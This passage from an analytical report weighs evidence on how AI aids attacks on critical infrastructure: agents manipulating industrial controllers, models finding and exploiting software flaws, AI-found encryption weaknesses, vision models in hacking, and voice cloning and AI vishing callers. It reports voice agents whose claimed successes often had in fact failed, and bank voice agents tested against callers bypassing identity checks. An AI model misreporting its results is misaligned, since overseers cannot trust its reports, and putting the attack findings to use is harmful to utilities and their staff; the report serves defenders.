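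Destroying the controller is a failure for an attacker who wants lasting, hidden control, and practising on rare equipment becomes expensive when each mistake may ruin a unit. But the plant still loses a controller if a clumsy intruder wrecks it. Agents that make more mistakes than skilled people could therefore cause more accidental damage while being worse at sabotage. Forescout sees the same danger for defenders, who might let an authorised agent test their own equipment.

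### Plans, simulations and hardware compared

Only Zhou and colleagues directly compared simulated and real controllers. They repeated their test on a simulated controller that used one common protocol. Agents changed a relevant value in all 60 of these runs, compared with 137 of 240 on the real PLCs. A test that uses only such a controller could therefore badly overstate how easily agents get access to industrial equipment.

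Once a run had changed a relevant value, the results were similar, with 50% reaching the goal with the software controller and 55% with the real ones. This suggests that simulated controllers are good enough for studying how agents manipulate a process, but both versions used the same simulated tanks and heaters. Real water can be colder than in the simulation, and real valves stick. Only tests on physical machinery would show whether such problems stop an agent, and those tests are slow, expensive and hard to repeat, especially if the agent breaks the machinery.

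No published test has had the same models plan an attack and then carry it out, so nobody knows how many of the plans that Frenos counted as successful would work. Frenos gave its models information about the target, AISI gave its agents access to the network, and Zhou and colleagues gave theirs a reachable controller. Multiplying the success rates from these tests would not give the chance of a complete attack succeeding, because the models and targets were different and the chance of success at one step depends on how the attacker got through the previous one.

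The two kinds of hardware result are consistent. The agents in PLCBench needed no exploit, because the controllers accepted changes from anyone who could reach them over the network, while Forescout's experiment required one and was far harder. Attackers have usually worked without exploits too, as the CyberAv3ngers group did in 2023. AI agents currently seem much better at using access that a controller already allows than at breaking into a secured one. Taking controllers off the internet and restricting who can change their settings should therefore still block the kind of attack that agents do best.

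Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Keppler and colleagues tested people without AI on the same tasks, so how much AI helps an attacker remains unmeasured. A control engineer might find the single-tank task trivial without AI. The gain could be large for someone with no industrial training, since GPT 5.5 needed only a description of the process and a goal.

Agents did best on a single tank behind a controller that was easy to communicate with, and worst on linked processes behind unfamiliar equipment. This suggests that operators of small-town water systems have more to worry about than refinery operators, because a water tower is much more like the single tank than a refinery is.

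## Weaknesses AI has found in real software

In 2026, AI models found thousands of mistakes in widely shared software. These matter to critical infrastructure because an attacker trying to reach a plant's controllers usually has to get past ordinary software first. Governments and utilities run the same operating systems, web software and encryption as everyone else, often without knowing every component they depend on. A mistake in Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet, therefore endangers ministries, hospitals and grid operators at the same time.

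To do harm with a software flaw, an attacker must turn it into a working exploit, then use it on an important system that nobody has fixed or shielded. Many flaws never get that far, for example because outsiders can't reach the faulty code. There is much better public evidence on how many flaws AI finds than on how many of them would help someone attack a utility.

### Thousands of flaws, few fixes

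In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. More than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so the company withheld nearly all the details, and outsiders could not verify most of the claim. Anthropic also wrote that the model had found thousands of zero-days "across critical infrastructure", which most likely means flaws in software that infrastructure relies on, rather than thousands of flaws in power stations themselves. By May, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*, the company and its partners, which include Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

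Anthropic (2026) keeps a public tally of what Mythos Preview and its other Claude models have found in open-source software. These are the figures up to 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| Those firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
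| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

Six security firms hired by Anthropic reproduce each finding they review, decide whether it is real and how serious it is, and write a report for the maintainers. They confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. The confirmed flaws include bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers don't plan to fix because the code is hard to reach, so not all of them were new or dangerous. Anthropic prioritizes findings that look serious for review, so the rate may not hold for the roughly 31,600 that the firms have not reviewed. If even half of those are real, the total number of real flaws would exceed 20,000.

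Anthropic sent most of the reports, covering 3,225 findings, straight to maintainers without this check, so some may be false alarms. Only 1,862 reports went through the outside firms, leaving about 4,100 confirmed findings that had not reached maintainers by that route. Some of these were already known, but Anthropic says many real flaws are waiting because it and the firms can't report them fast enough.

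As far as Anthropic knew, maintainers had fixed 12% of the flaws reported to them, and a fix protects only those who install it. *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns organisations about the coming work of patching decades of neglected software.

Some of the flaws Anthropic has made public are in software that matters to governments and utilities. They affect Linux and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, as well as DHIS2, which health ministries in many countries use to manage their data, and open62541, which industrial equipment uses to communicate. Anthropic lists the DHIS2 and open62541 flaws as high severity.

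The tally has no comparison group, so it can't measure uplift. Skilled people and older automated tools also find flaws in these projects, but nobody gave them the same budget and year to see how many they would find. The tally also provides little information about industrial controllers, because most of their makers keep the code secret, and Forescout's researchers had to work without it.

### From a flaw to a working exploit

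OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra could also exploit flaws and, based on the results, rated the model "Critical", its level for models that can attack well-defended systems on their own. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) dates the announcement to 1 September.

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold* reports the results that put Astra over that threshold. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. In a separate test that used recently disclosed flaws, it found two zero-days on its own. It also escaped a browser's sandbox, the protected environment in which web pages run, and combined several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system.

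The ExploitBench score matters most to organisations that patch slowly. The other results are closer to what the Critical level describes, but there are few of them, and the definition refers to "many" hardened systems. OpenAI also wrote the definition and graded its own model. It had some reason to be cautious about giving the rating, because a Critical model needs extra safeguards before release. But the rating also advertises the model as powerful, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

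Irregular tested Astra with OpenAI's cooperation and published more about its method. Its FrontierCyber suite has 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Each challenge has a goal that the testers can verify.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

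Astra solved 86 challenges (38%) and Sol solved 34 (15%), a gap far too large to be luck. An attacker who left the model to work alone would succeed about 2.5 times as often with Astra as with Sol. Irregular's smaller puzzles on finding and exploiting flaws had shown much less difference, with Sol at 85% and Astra at 100%, and had greatly overstated both models' ability against real products.

The difficulty labels predicted the models' results poorly, except that elite challenges were hard for both models. Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and Astra did better on hard than on medium. Evidently, people's expectations of difficulty don't quite match what is difficult for models, so a utility shouldn't assume that a product is safe because an expert would struggle to break it.

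Some challenges require only a known flaw, so solving one doesn't always involve a zero-day. Irregular describes in general terms three of the zero-days that Astra found. One was in a widely used database system and would let an attacker who could reach the server run commands on it. Another was in a common browser, but the testers had switched off the browser's sandbox, so a real attack would need a further flaw. The third let a phone app change text messages that it only had permission to read. The database flaw is probably the most serious for a government department. However, careful organisations keep their databases off the open internet, so an attacker would usually have to be inside the network already.

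### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Roughly 70% of websites whose server language is known use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws found through AI-assisted research. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that, under the right conditions, an outsider with no account could use the flaws to run code on a server. Both scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026).

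In this case, AI seems to have helped more with working out how to exploit the flaws than with finding them. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that one of the flaws was already known from a 2024 security audit. At the time, nobody knew how to use it to take over a server, and work on it kept stalling because every possible fix risked breaking other software or causing new problems. In 2026, researchers scanned PHP with tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, and one of these researchers, at the security firm Calif, reported both flaws on 11 August. The reports made the full danger clear, and fixing the flaws became the PHP Foundation's top security priority.

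OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same two flaws in their own audits within a year, so an attacker with similar tools could probably have found them too. This is some evidence that attackers would have found many of the flaws that defenders found, even without their help. It is only one case, though, and the overlap may be much smaller for obscure software, which is a less obvious target than PHP.

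*Black October* (Scribner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's view that AI found the flaws before attackers did. *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit PHP on 17 October, four days before the fixes, but couldn't tell whether it would have worked. This is compatible with OpenAI's claim, because Calif had reported the flaws two months earlier. By October, however, information about the flaws was getting out. Calif published a video of its exploit by mistake, and another company released software containing the fix early, so attackers could study the fix while most users were still waiting for it. The foundation brought its announcement forward by a day.

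Companies and governments took websites offline while they installed the fixes. Greig puts the number in the hundreds and Scribner in the dozens. Greig links to a post by Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that manages main roads and waterways. These shutdowns were precautions, and a public agency's website is usually separate from the systems that operate its locks and bridges. A day after the fixes, Scribner reported that many organisations had so far avoided massive real-world harm.

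The longer-term problem is old software. An analysis that Greig cites found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them openly reported versions that PHP's developers no longer fix. That doesn't prove each one was vulnerable, but the security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch. Even organisations that patched promptly had to patch again within a month. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that the developers fixed seven more critical flaws in November, including one left over from an incomplete October fix.

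### A zero-day from a criminal group

Defenders or testers drove the work on PHP and FrontierCyber, but in May 2026 Google described a case in which criminals had used AI to find a zero-day and write the exploit. The flaw, in a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems, let an attacker get around two-factor authentication, the second check after a password. Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026) reports that Google says it caught the group before mass exploitation began. HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* reports only that Google may have prevented mass exploitation.

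An investigated case like this is better evidence of what attackers do than any benchmark, and Google can observe attacks that most researchers never see. But Google didn't name the tool or the AI model, so outsiders can check very little. It said it didn't believe the group had used its own model, Gemini. Unless the model is known, nobody can tell whether a company's safeguards failed or the criminals ran an open-weight model that had none.

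The case doesn't show how much AI helped either, because the same group might have found the flaw without AI or bought a different one. HotHardware concludes that the case confirms a drastic shortening of the time attackers need, which is a lot to infer from one example. It is also unclear what the group could have reached. Someone who gets around the second check normally still needs the password, so the attackers would probably have needed stolen passwords too. However, system administration tools are valuable targets because one tool may control many machines.

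### Weaknesses in encryption

Encryption keeps messages secret and lets a machine check that a command or software update comes from its real sender. It relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. A product's maker can fix a programmer's mistake, but a weakness in the mathematics affects every product that uses the same encryption method, however carefully it was programmed. The lasting remedy is to replace the method.

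The first public reports of AI models finding such weaknesses came in July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers used Mythos Preview to significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and to find a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use.

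On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

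Three days earlier, the NSA, which breaks codes and protects classified networks for the US, had said in a joint statement with CISA and the White House's cyber office that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. In that notice, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the agency points out that critical infrastructure also depends on cryptography, and that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to decrypt later. This is a greater worry for a ministry that must keep secrets for decades than for a waterworks whose pump commands are worthless to a spy a day later.

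Britain's NCSC gave the clearest outside confirmation. According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, and Whitehouse did not explain how it had been validated.

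Some early coverage confused these findings with research that Anthropic had published on 30 November. That research used AI and slightly reduced confidence in the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards, without breaking either. Whitehouse said the new discovery was "not in the same ballpark". Governments are urging everyone to adopt the post-quantum standards, which don't share the undisclosed weaknesses of the older methods.

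Independent experts can't yet judge how serious the December findings are. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as he understands it, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy. Before the companies issued their statement, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

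A weakness can be real but impractical to exploit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that breaking a cipher takes 2¹²⁸ steps and a new method cuts this to 2¹⁰⁰. The attack would be about 268 million times faster, but a machine performing a trillion steps a second would still need about 40 billion years. Attackers couldn't use the discovery, though it would be important to mathematicians and a good reason to expect further improvements.

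Anthropic and OpenAI appear to take the findings seriously. Both had planned to replace their own encryption several years from now, but have moved that forward to the first half of 2027, while the NCSC still gives organisations until the end of 2030 for their highest-priority systems. This may be partly because an AI company can change its software faster than a ministry can.

Utilities will find the move to quantum-resistant encryption harder, because a plant that buys an encrypted controller this winter may still be running it in 2040. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the NSA told organisations to identify equipment they can't patch. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote the agency's warning that buying equipment without the new protections could mean "costly hardware replacement" later. The encryption hardly matters for some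 controllers, though, since the ones in PLCBench accepted changes from anyone who could reach them.

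## What models that read images add

The flaws that AI found in PHP, Linux and OpenSSL were mistakes in code, which a model reads as text. Attackers also use visual information. In Ukraine in 2015, for example, the intruders worked through the operators' own screens. A model that reads images could help an agent use graphical software, follow a diagram or scanned manual, or get information from a photograph. Developers have measured these abilities, but no study seems to have compared an attacker's performance on the same task with and without images, so the uplift from vision is unknown.

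### OpenAI's first tests of image input

OpenAI made a version of GPT-4 that reads images widely available in September 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes a cybersecurity test of whether the model could use images to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. OpenAI worried that a powerful, easily available CAPTCHA solver would let such programs in and let AI systems use services meant for people. The model had to pick the right answer from five options, which is easier than most real CAPTCHAs. The card doesn't link this ability to an attack on a critical system. CyberAv3ngers didn't need a CAPTCHA solver to take over water controllers that year, because the controllers had a factory password or none at all.

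OpenAI also had outside experts try to misuse the model or find its faults, a practice called red-teaming. The card concentrates on six areas where their feedback was especially useful, including scientific skill, medical advice and disinformation, but not cybersecurity. It also does not name cybersecurity among the other dangers, such as weapons development, for which OpenAI kept its earlier assessment of GPT-4 because image input "does not meaningfully alter the capabilities".

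Images could also weaken a model's safeguards, because a filter that checks only typed text will miss a forbidden request sent as an image. OpenAI added software that reads and checks text in images. In an internal test on screenshots of forbidden requests, the system met the company's target of refusing them all. OpenAI drew the requests from a set it already had, so the result is weaker evidence of how the system would handle new ones.

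OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) covers a model that accepts text, images, audio and video. More than 100 outside testers tried the model, but the hacking test covered only text. The model attempted 172 capture-the-flag tasks on a system with no graphical display. With ten attempts at each, it solved 19% of the high-school tasks, none of the college ones and 1% of the professional ones. OpenAI rated its cybersecurity risk "Low". According to a footnote, the company also evaluated text and vision and found no risks beyond those in its earlier cards.

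That conclusion is now a poor guide to current models. GPT-4o often stuck with a failed strategy or missed the key insight in a task, and reading images better would not have fixed either problem. A model that can already hack well might benefit more from seeing the screen.

By September 2026, models were good at hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports four cyber tests, all of which involve finding or exploiting software flaws. It doesn't describe any of them as using images. In one test, Mythos 5.1 wrote a full exploit for part of the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 attempts (98%), with some of the browser's usual protections absent. That leaves little room for images to improve the result, but they might still help at other stages of an attack, which these tests don't cover.

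One of Anthropic's misuse tests gives the model 112 harmful tasks to do on a computer, using both a graphical interface and typed commands. Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71% of the tasks without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in its products. The tasks concern surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse, so the result isn't about infrastructure. The test also measures how often the model refuses, not how well it does the tasks.

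### Operating a computer by looking at it

*OSWorld*, from XLANG Lab, is the usual test of whether a model can work a graphical interface. Academic researchers built it with the software company Salesforce. It gives an AI agent ordinary jobs to do in desktop programs and web applications on a real operating system. According to Steel.dev, which tracks results on such tests, people completed 72.36% of the original 369 tasks, and the best early model completed 12.24%.

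Models have since passed that human score. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) collected scores between 78.7% and 85.4% from developers' own documents. By August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed official results of 86.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 90.2% for the top entry, a specialised agent. Fable 5 worked without the text outline of the screen that some agents get. The comparison with people is rough, because XLANG Lab corrected faulty tasks in July 2025, after the human test.

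The successor, OSWorld 2.0, has 108 much longer tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 earned 77.9% of the available credit but fully completed only 41.7% of the tasks. Anthropic counted a task as failed if it triggered the product's safeguards, which may have lowered both figures slightly.

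How much the gap between the two scores matters would depend on the attacker's goal. Completing four-fifths of the job might be enough to disrupt a service, but probably not to cause one particular physical effect.

None of these sources connects its scores to an attack on a critical system. *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025) notes that industrial operator panels typically rely on touch and deep menus. These panels somewhat resemble the software in OSWorld, but the equipment they control can keep changing while an agent works out what to click next, as when a tank is filling. A high OSWorld score is therefore good evidence that a model can navigate a ministry's office software, but much weaker evidence that it can run a control room.

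### Diagrams, manuals and photographs

Early models read diagrams badly. OpenAI found that GPT-4V sometimes merged labels that were close together, missed characters and symbols, and failed to recognise where things were or what the colours meant. Much of the meaning of an engineering drawing depends on position, and a valve label attached to the wrong pipe is worse than no label. OpenAI found that GPT-4o also made frequent errors on complex scientific figures.

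Newer models do much better if they can work on the image with software, for example by cropping it to enlarge a detail. Anthropic gives these results for Fable 5.1:

| Test | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Chartography: reading 100 specialised charts | 42.6% | 86.2% |
| BenchCAD: rebuilding industrial parts from pictures | 0.437 | 0.843 |
| GDP.pdf: answering questions about professional documents | 85.4% | 85.1% |

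BenchCAD shows the model several views of a part and asks for code that reproduces its shape. The score compares the two shapes:

overlap = volume that both shapes fill ÷ volume that at least one of them fills

A perfect copy scores 1. The measure is strict, since two equal blocks that overlap by half score only 0.33. The model scored 0.843, so it gets most of the shape right.

These figures may already be slightly low, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported further improvements in vision two months later.

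The card does not link any of the three tests to an attack. BenchCAD comes closest to industrial equipment, but its pictures show single parts. Getting a valve's shape right would help only a little in understanding a treatment plant, which also requires knowing how hundreds of parts connect and how a change in one affects the others.

OfficeQA, a test made by the software company Databricks, asks questions about old US Treasury bulletins and allows a rough comparison between reading scanned pages as images and reading them as text. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 answered 57.9% of the 133 harder questions correctly when Databricks had it read the pages as images. Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model, answered 67.1% correctly when Anthropic gave it the extracted text. The two companies used different setups, which may explain part of the nine-point gap. A model that can answer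 more than half of such questions from images could probably extract a lot from a scanned equipment manual.

The evidence on photographs dates from 2023, when OpenAI tested whether GPT-4V could tell where pictures from public collections were taken. In most cases it could get no closer than the city. OpenAI treated this as a privacy problem for people who don't want to be found and did not connect it to infrastructure. The address of a waterworks is seldom secret in any case. GPT-4V was one of the first models that could read images, so its results are a poor guide to how precisely a 2026 model can locate a photograph.

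### Hacking with different views of the screen

*HackWorld* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of vision in hacking. The paper argues that modern web applications require an agent to understand what is on the screen. It tested six models on 36 deliberately vulnerable web applications from past hacking competitions, giving them more than 20 security tools and up to 30 steps per attempt. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved four, and the newer Claude 4 Sonnet solved none.

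Each model tried the applications with three different views of the screen:

| What the agent saw | Solved, all six models |
|---|---|
| A screenshot | 7 of 216 |
| A screenshot and a text outline of the screen | 7 of 216 |
| A screenshot with its parts marked | 6 of 216 |

Ren and colleagues found no significant difference. They conclude that reasoning, planning and tool use limit agents more than what they can see does. That may be right, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. If the true success rate with one view were 3%, and another view doubled it, researchers would need roughly 750 attempts with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ren and colleagues had 216, on only 36 applications.

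Every view also included an image, so the experiment compares the views with each other but doesn't test a text-only agent. The challenges come from public collections, so someone else could run that test on the same ones.

Ren and colleagues also accepted answers that were up to five characters off, in case the agent had found the hidden text but copied it wrongly from the screen. A real login page would reject a password with even one wrong character. An agent that receives the same password as text can copy it exactly, so working from images is a handicap for some tasks.

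*Multimodal-SEA* (2026) runs 86 scenarios on seven models, with and without multimodal material, for 602 pairs. It tests whether someone can deceive the AI agents, so a large difference between the two conditions would show that pictures help to fool an agent, but not that reading images helps an agent carry out an attack.

Researchers in the field know that these tests need a text-only comparison. If a model can answer from the wording of the question, the test isn't measuring vision. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026), which describes a small Spanish-language model for security work, calls this comparison the most important control, but the developers ran only part of it.

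Outside security, *ProAgentBench* (2026) tested models that try to offer computer users help before they ask for it. It gave models either a screenshot or the words that text-recognition software had extracted from it. GPT-4o mini was right 52.5% of the time with the screenshot and 54.9% with the words. Qwen3-VL-Plus, in one setting, was right 50.6% of the time with the screenshot and 51.6% with the words. The screenshot didn't help much, but the models did poorly either way, so the task may have been too hard for them.

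This suggests a fairer baseline for attackers too. Text-recognition software is old and cheap, and a text-only model can use its output. Applied to vision, the uplift ratio of Vaccaro and colleagues would be

U = (success rate with the images) ÷ (success rate with text extracted from the same images)

Comparing a model that sees the screen with one that gets nothing from it would overstate the benefit of vision, because ordinary software can extract the screen's text. That text mostly lacks layout, such as which line joins which tank. An experiment on a plant diagram might therefore find much more uplift from vision than one on a login page.

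### How much of an attack is visual

Good evidence supports the view that vision adds little. Models have had their greatest successes with source code, commands and network traffic, which are all text. The argument also holds for some industrial equipment. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, GPT 5.5 usually reached its goal by exchanging data with the controller, and it never had to find a button on an operator's panel.

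But the researchers had told the agent what the process was. An intruder in a real plant might have to work that out from images such as the operators' screens and the drawings in a manual. If the hardest step in sabotage is understanding the plant, a model that could learn how it works from those images would help with that step. The tests so far show that models can read many kinds of picture, but not that they can learn from them how to damage a plant.

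A human attacker has less to gain from a model that reads images, because an intruder looking at a control screen can describe it to a text-only model in a few sentences. For a skilled team with one target, reading images would probably save only the time spent typing those descriptions. The group that attacked Ukraine's grid probably spent little of its long reconnaissance working out what the screens showed.

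Vision should matter more to an agent that works alone, because it has nobody to describe the screen. An agent that can read the screen itself could try many targets without a person at each one, which is uplift in scale. HackWorld's agents were far too weak to do this in 2025, and the much higher OSWorld scores of 2026 come from tests of harmless office work. Repeating HackWorld with current models and a text-only group would be an inexpensive way to measure how much has changed.

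## Voice cloning, voice agents and transcription

Staff at utilities and government departments regularly have to decide whether a caller is who they claim to be, such as when someone phones the help desk to reset a password. They often rely on a familiar voice or name, or on the caller seeming to know the organization, so an attacker who convinces them can get in without a software exploit.

Attackers are already good at deceiving people by phone without AI. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology (2026) describes a 2025 extortion campaign in which attackers phoned employees, talked them into granting access, and compromised dozens of organisations. Mandiant, a security company it quotes, says automated defences have more trouble with such calls than with mass emails because there is "a live person steering the conversation".

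So a successful call with an AI voice doesn't by itself show uplift. AI could still help by imitating a particular person the victim trusts, which few human callers can do, or by making calls without a human caller.

### Whether listeners can recognise a clone

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 American speakers and tested 604 listeners on the clones. In one experiment, 304 people heard pairs of short clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not tell them that some of the voices were artificial.

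| The two clips | Judged to be the same person (median) |
|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83.3% |
| Real recordings of two people with similar voices | 11.1% |

A clone passed for the real person about 7.5 times as often as a stranger with a similar voice did. This ratio somewhat overstates how much cloning helps, because the strangers weren't trying to imitate anyone and a good mimic would do better. The listeners also didn't know the speakers, and a close colleague might notice more. Still, the result is good evidence that cloning lets attackers imitate a specific person's voice, which most of them could not do before. Cloning matters less at a large help desk, where the staff have never heard most of the employees who call.

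The other 300 people heard one clip at a time and said whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real recordings, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If help desk staff did equally well and turned away everyone who sounded artificial, they would reject about 33% of genuine callers and accept 39% of the clones. Listeners did better with longer clips and with unscripted ones. The clips averaged about five seconds, so staff might do better in a real conversation.

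*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) reports an even worse result for recordings of the opening seconds of scam calls. Its 22 participants heard 16 recordings, half of them made with generic AI voices, and classified only 37.5% correctly. Most participants mistook six of the eight AI recordings for human and five of the eight human recordings for AI. But there were only two human speakers, and they read from a script with the hesitations written in, which may have made them sound artificial. The study supports the view that people are bad at telling AI voices from human ones, but it doesn't show that they generally do worse than chance.

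Listeners may also lean towards trusting cloned voices. The 2025 study *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* found a consistent bias towards labelling them as human. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI speech but did not make the listeners better at identifying it.

### AI systems that make the call

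*Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, Bowman and Kang, 2024) describes an early test of whether an AI agent could carry out a phone scam by itself. The agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, tried five scams five times each and completed nine of the 25 attempts (36%). With so few attempts, the true rate could be from about 20% to 55%. A researcher played a victim who believed everything, so the test measured whether the agent could complete the task, not whether it could persuade anyone.

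*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an AI system could persuade people to disclose sensitive information during a call. The 240 participants each played an employee of an invented company and took a call from the system, which got sensitive information from 52% of them. The figure was 77% among those given no warning about the risks and 33% among those given the strongest warning. If the study's four groups were equal in size, the margin of error on that 44-point difference is about 16 points, so the warnings almost certainly helped.

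Participants risked nothing by giving away an invented company's secrets, and those who weren't warned had little reason to guard them. Figueiredo and colleagues say their figures can't be applied directly to real victims. Their study also had no human callers for comparison, so the 52% success rate doesn't measure uplift.

Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring it in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, which combines a survey experiment on 4,100 US adults with 12 interviews. Participants heard recordings or read transcripts of scam calls, and the AI callers did about as well as human scammers. The caller's persuasiveness best predicted whether people would comply, regardless of whether they thought the caller was an AI or a person. A survey can't reproduce the pressure of a real call, but if the result holds, the uplift ratio for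 a single call is close to one, and teaching staff to recognise artificial voices would do little good.

The gain would then come from making more calls. Suppose each call to a utility's staff has an independent 5% chance of success (an invented figure). Twenty calls would give an attacker a 64% chance of at least one success, and 200 calls would make it nearly certain. However, one of those 200 people would probably report the call, and the utility could then warn the others.

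AI callers may not be much cheaper than human ones. Figueiredo and colleagues put the cost of AI calls at $0.50 to $1.16 per success. A human caller would cost $1 per success, assuming a hypothetical wage of $3 an hour, six calls an hour and success in half of them. Criminals already run call centres, and the bigger advantage for them may be that they no longer have to find and manage enough people who speak the victim's language convincingly.

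Voice agents still have difficulty with longer conversations. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) tested commercial systems on realistic customer-service calls and found that they completed 17.3% to 44.7% of them. The success rate was 56.3% when the customer had two requests and 23.8% when there were four. 2,072 calls appeared successful to the simulated customer, but a check of the results showed that 54% of them had failed. These agents were answering calls and had to change accounts correctly, which is a stricter test than getting one password from someone. Still, an attacker who left such an agent to work alone could not rely on its report of what it had achieved.

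### AI systems that answer the call

Organisations are also putting voice agents on their phone lines, so attackers may reach one instead of a staff member. *VAmoS Bench* (2026) tested eleven such agents on simulated bank calls. In some calls, the caller tried to get around the identity check.

| What the caller did | Calls the agents handled correctly |
|---|---|
| Tried to bypass the check through a branch manager | 33 of 33 |
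| Applied pressure as a supposed bank employee | 32 of 33 |
| Claimed to have passed the check already | 29 of 33 |
| Asked which detail had been wrong | 13 of 33 |
| Tried to get a name or address | 11 of 33 |

The agents withstood direct pressure well but were much less reliable at keeping details confidential. A call could fail without a leak, because the agents also had to complete the rest of the call correctly and the test counted ungraded calls as failures. The perfect score of 33 successes in 33 calls is still consistent with a true failure rate as high as 9%.

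Replacing a utility's help desk with an agent like these might make it harder for callers to gain access by bullying, but might also give patient callers more chances to collect personal details. Without a comparison to human staff taking the same calls, we can't tell whether the agent would be safer overall.

### Officials impersonated in 2025

In May 2025 the FBI warned that since April people had been posing as senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the targets were current or former senior officials in federal or state government. The impostors were trying to get into personal accounts, which could help them reach other officials. In the warning, the FBI didn't say how many victims there were or how it knew the voices were artificial.

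The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (December 2025) traced the activity back to 2023. The impostors also posed as White House officials, Cabinet members and members of Congress, and asked for authentication codes, copies of passports and money. Most made contact by text message, so cloned voices were only part of the campaign, and the FBI doesn't separate the results of the cloned voices from those of the texts.

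Both warnings recommend listening closely for signs of a clone, though both say a clone can sound nearly identical to the real person. The listening experiments suggest this advice will often fail. The FBI's other advice, to find the person's number independently and call it, is much better because it also works against human impostors.

The best-known case involved Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. In mid-June 2025 someone opened an account in his name on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. According to a State Department cable quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*, the impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them.

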